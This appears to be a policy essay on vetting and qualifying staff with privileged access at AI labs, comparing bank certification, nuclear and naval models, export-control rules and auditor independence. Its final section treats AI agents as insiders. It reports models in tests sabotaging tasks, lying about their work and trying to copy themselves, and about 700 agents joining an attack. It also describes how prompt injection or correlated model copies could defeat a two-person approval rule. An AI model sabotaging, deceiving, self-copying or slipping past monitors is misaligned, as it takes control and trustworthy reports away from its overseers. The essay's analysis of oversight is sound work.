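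A certificate is much less rigorous than a naval qualification, however. Some jobs, such as giving investment advice to the public, require an exam, but for most the firm can rely on an annual appraisal. If the firm refuses a certificate, it must give the employee written reasons. The employee can't ask the regulator to overturn the decision and would normally have to challenge it at an employment tribunal.

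The evidence that the regime works comes mostly from people with a stake in it. In 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the largest firms, reported that about 95% of the firms it had surveyed thought the regime was improving individuals' behaviour. But firms were unlikely to tell their own regulator that its rules were useless. In 2019 the Financial Conduct Authority, the other regulator, found that many banks could not show that their assessments for certifying staff were effective or consistent, as the objection about paperwork predicts. No one has compared similar banks with and without the regime, because it covered all of them at once.

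TSB's failed computer migration shows the value and limits of naming a responsible person. In April 2018 the bank moved 5.2 million customers to a new system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Service did not return to normal until December. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that the supplier running the system was ready. The regulator had approved him as a senior manager, but that did not prevent the bad launch, and the fine came five years later. Still, the regulator knew whose decision it was, which it often had not known after the financial crisis.

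The burden is harder to establish, because it is mainly managers' and personnel departments' time. If an annual assessment takes three hours, a bank with 5,000 certified staff spends 15,000 hours a year on it, equivalent to about nine full-time jobs. Firms complained enough that in July 2025 the Treasury proposed taking the certification rules out of the statute, so that regulators could replace them with something lighter. The Treasury aimed to halve the burden of the whole regime. The regulators separately proposed no longer requiring firms to certify the same person several times for overlapping jobs.

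If each person's annual assessment took three hours, a lab with 340 privileged staff would spend about 1,000 hours a year on assessments. The British experience suggests that this burden becomes a serious problem when the rules cover too many people whose work isn't dangerous.

### What governments now ask of lab staff

A government can abruptly decide who may work with a model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. RUSI quotes the letter as covering "foreign national Anthropic employees" as well as customers. According to RUSI, officials were worried about a flaw that might let adversaries get round the models' safeguards.

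Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide and stopped its own foreign staff from using them. The department lifted the order on 30 June. For 18 days, foreign staff who had helped build the models could not use them, whatever their record or skill. Just Security points out that the settlement applied only to those two models, so the government could impose a similar order on any lab's next model.

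Under long-standing US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Defence and chip companies manage this with technology control plans, which set out who may see what and include screening, training and records of access. Just Security recommends that AI labs adopt similar plans, with vetting that depends on what each person can access.

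Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists. People who work with unreleased models or run tests of dangerous abilities would answer questions about travel and business ties. The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would go through something like a government security clearance, with continuous checks afterwards. Some Chinese nationals would still need an individual export licence, and a lab might have to keep them off tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model.

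This is a much better fit than a ban based on nationality, as a recent case shows. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, and prosecutors accused him of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that his lawyer stressed that prosecutors had charged him only with illegal recording, not with stealing secrets or working for a foreign government.

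He is a Saudi citizen and a permanent resident of the United States, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. Export rules treat permanent residents like citizens, so they would not have restricted him. Prosecutors also alleged that he had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him. If that is true, asking him about foreign contacts might have revealed it, or at least forced him to lie.

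The government has offered to help with such checks. In June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence, energy and intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", but the agencies don't have to offer it, and the memorandum gives nobody a legal right to any of the help. The deadline passed in early October, and it isn't clear that any agency has begun vetting a lab's staff.

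Slow background checks may be less of an obstacle than they used to be. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which investigates people for security clearances, is using AI to make many small decisions before a human looks at the case. But faster checks aren't necessarily better at finding the rare spy.

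California law complicates private vetting. An employer there that buys an investigative report on someone from an outside firm must tell the person in writing what the inquiry covers, get their written permission and offer them a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, who works for a group that counters economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because nobody wants to give a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Federal law also stops most private employers from using lie detectors, which some weapons programmes rely on.

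Just Security suggests that federal agencies could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state's procedures for a few defined jobs. Either would solve the employer's problem, but an employee might then lose a role because of a file she can't read or correct. If labs take this route, an independent person with a clearance ought to be able to review the file on her behalf.

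None of these measures deals with competence, and neither does the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord has four commitments: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee everything (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). It doesn't cover what the teams that run and check the controls should know or how a company should vet them. It also adds no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

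State laws come slightly closer. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and from their own staff. It also singles out employees whose job is to assess or manage serious risks, but only to protect them from retaliation if they report those dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

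Congress may go further after the November elections gave Democrats control of both houses. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Testers routinely disable safeguards to find out what a model can do, so under such a law every lab would need a clear record of who may do this and when. Staff themselves would probably demand a qualification to show that they had acted within their authority.

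The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort to rewrite the bill without its Republican co-author. As described so far, neither version would require labs to examine their staff.

### Four ways to decide who passes

If a legislature or the labs did want a requirement, they would have to choose who runs it.

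| Arrangement | Nearest example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab qualifies its own staff | Google's on-call training | Examiners know the system and can update the exam in days | The lab can lower the standard when it is in a hurry |
| The labs share an examiner | INPO, the nuclear power companies' institute | Nobody can avoid the exam by joining another member lab | Rivals have to let each other's experts see their systems |
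| An outsider audits each lab's scheme | British bank certification, in part | The lab keeps its own exam, but someone checks it | The auditor may depend on the lab for work |
| The state licenses individuals | The NRC's reactor operator licences | A lab that ignored a refusal would break the law | It is slow, and a government could use it for other purposes |

Suppose a lab is two weeks from a major launch and has three qualified release approvers. One fails her yearly requalification because she did not notice that half of the tests had used an older version of the model.

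If the lab runs its own scheme, the examiners may work for the executive who has promised a launch. Without asking them to cheat, he can suggest a provisional pass until the lab is less busy, and they may find that reasonable. The Navy also examines its own people, but headquarters runs the engineer's examination and the ship's captain has no say in the result. A lab could easily copy this by having examiners report to a committee of the board.

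An examiner shared among labs would have no stake in the launch date. But she would have to understand each lab's tests, and if she came from a competitor, she would learn about an unreleased model. The power companies that founded INPO had little reason to hide things from one another, since most sold electricity in separate areas, but AI labs compete for the same customers and employees.

A shared body could also let the labs control the job market. In 2010 Apple, Google and four other companies settled with the Justice Department over agreements not to recruit each other's staff. If the labs pooled their exam results, they would need to prove that they weren't blacklisting people, and someone who failed would have few other places to work. It would be safer for a shared body to write common cases and train examiners, and let each lab decide who passes.

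An outside auditor might not find the failed result until months later, and would then ask who signed the release. Expecting that question might be enough to deter the executive. An auditor can also re-examine a random sample of qualified people, which could reveal problems that an inspection of records cannot. If 34 of a lab's 340 qualified staff should not have passed, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time.

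Much depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. Under a draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly review each lab. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the labs could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator would still have a reason to be lenient if the lab could hire someone else next time. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill as an early private draft and one of several competing proposals. The bill covers evaluations of labs and models, but a similar rule could cover staff qualification.

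Unusually good evidence on this point comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues changed the system for a random group of factories. They assigned the auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Pollution is easier to measure than competence, but a government could assign and pay lab auditors in the same way. The White House Accord has no such provision, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor and no single method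 of testing.

A state licence would settle the case at once, since an unlicensed approver could not legally sign. It would also be the hardest option to set up, because the government would need examiners who understood systems that change every few months, and it would compete with the labs for the same small group of people. The Straits Times reports salaries of $200,000 to about $500,000 for counterintelligence jobs at AI and chip companies, well above what governments pay. The June letter to Anthropic is another reason for caution, because an administration that can withdraw every foreign employee's access overnight might use a licence for the same purpose, or to punish a company it dislikes.

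An outside audit of each lab's own scheme therefore looks like the most practical requirement for now, provided the lab can't choose a friendly auditor. It would let labs try different exams before anyone sets a standard. The legal obligation could be as short as the British one. A lab would have to list its privileged roles, decide every year whether each person in them is fit for the job, and open the evidence to inspection.

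### When AI agents hold the privileges

All four arrangements assume that the people with privileges do the work themselves, but AI is increasingly doing it. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and in August 2026 it "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make that estimate, so it may be too high. OpenAI said in September that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, although people still had to step in on more than half of the successful longer tasks.

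An AI agent that changes a filter or moves a saved model usually gets permission from the employee who started it or from an account made for the purpose. This in effect gives the agent a privileged role, although nobody has vetted it and the company can't fire it.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations should treat AI agents as insiders. The paper is about government agencies, but its reasoning applies to labs. An insider threat requires authorised access and a harmful action, and official definitions don't require the insider to intend harm. AI models now have authorised access, and in tests some have sabotaged tasks, lied about what they had done and tried to copy themselves. Pistillo and colleagues accept that models may behave differently in real use, but existing insider programmes mostly cover "a person", so nobody is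 responsible for checking whether they do.

They go too far in calling the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the one that human staff pose. Nobody can bribe an agent or threaten its family, although an attacker may be able to trick it with instructions hidden in a web page. Agents also come in identical copies, which undermines the two-person rule. If two human approvers each let through 5% of bad requests and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same bad request about once in 400 times. Two copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes, so both could miss as many as 1 in 20. Copies can also help one another, as about 700 of OpenAI's agents did in July when they joined the attack on Hugging Face. At least one of the two approvals should come from a person.

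In one respect agents are easier to qualify than people, because a lab can put a model through the same drill 1,000 times in an afternoon. But a perfect score, like a clean set of release tests, wouldn't rule out rare errors, and an agent that takes 10,000 privileged actions a day could still get up to 30 of them wrong. The result also lapses whenever the lab changes the model, and it means much less if the model can tell a drill from real work.

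Pistillo and colleagues therefore want continuous monitoring, a list of behaviours that disqualify a model, and a procedure for withdrawing its access immediately. This resembles the Navy's practice of taking a watchstander off duty first and examining her again later. Labs may be some way from doing this. AI policy researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that AI companies have often used models internally without deploying safeguards.

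Human qualification matters less for some tasks when agents can do them. There is little point in drilling a person to type a rollback command in under ten minutes if an agent does it in ten seconds. Instead, she needs to be able to decide what the agents may do and notice when they do something else. If ten agents each take 60 privileged actions an hour and she can check one action a minute, she sees only a tenth of them. So she has to choose which actions should wait for her approval, and know what a monitoring program is likely to miss.

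A qualification card for this job would include some new items. The candidate would list every permission her agents hold and explain why each agent needs the ones it has. She would find three harmful actions that an examiner had hidden among 500 ordinary ones. She would stop a group of agents that had started other agents, then prove that none was still running.

The older skills would still matter, because a supervisor who can't do the work has trouble judging it. That is why the Navy trains officers in the jobs of the sailors they will supervise. Keeping those skills is harder for supervisors of agents, because skills fade without practice and the agents do most of the work that would provide it. A lab could have each supervisor run a shift without agents once a month. Work would be slower that day, and some staff would think the exercise pointless, but they would need the skills if the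 agents had to be switched off.

McLemore and Jimenez thought that training for naval AI should teach operators not to trust algorithms blindly, and that shutting a system down is not always the safest choice. If a supervisor at a lab stopped an agent halfway through moving customers to a new model, half of them might be left with no filter. She needs to know the service well enough to foresee this.

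Agents also make it harder to assign blame. Under Khanna's planned bill, employees could face prosecution for disabling safeguards. If an agent disabled one while using an employee's permissions, a court would have to decide whether the employee had disabled it. Her best defence might be that she limited the agent's access, set up an alarm and stopped the agent when the alarm sounded. An examiner could have tested her ability to do all three before the lab gave her agents to supervise.
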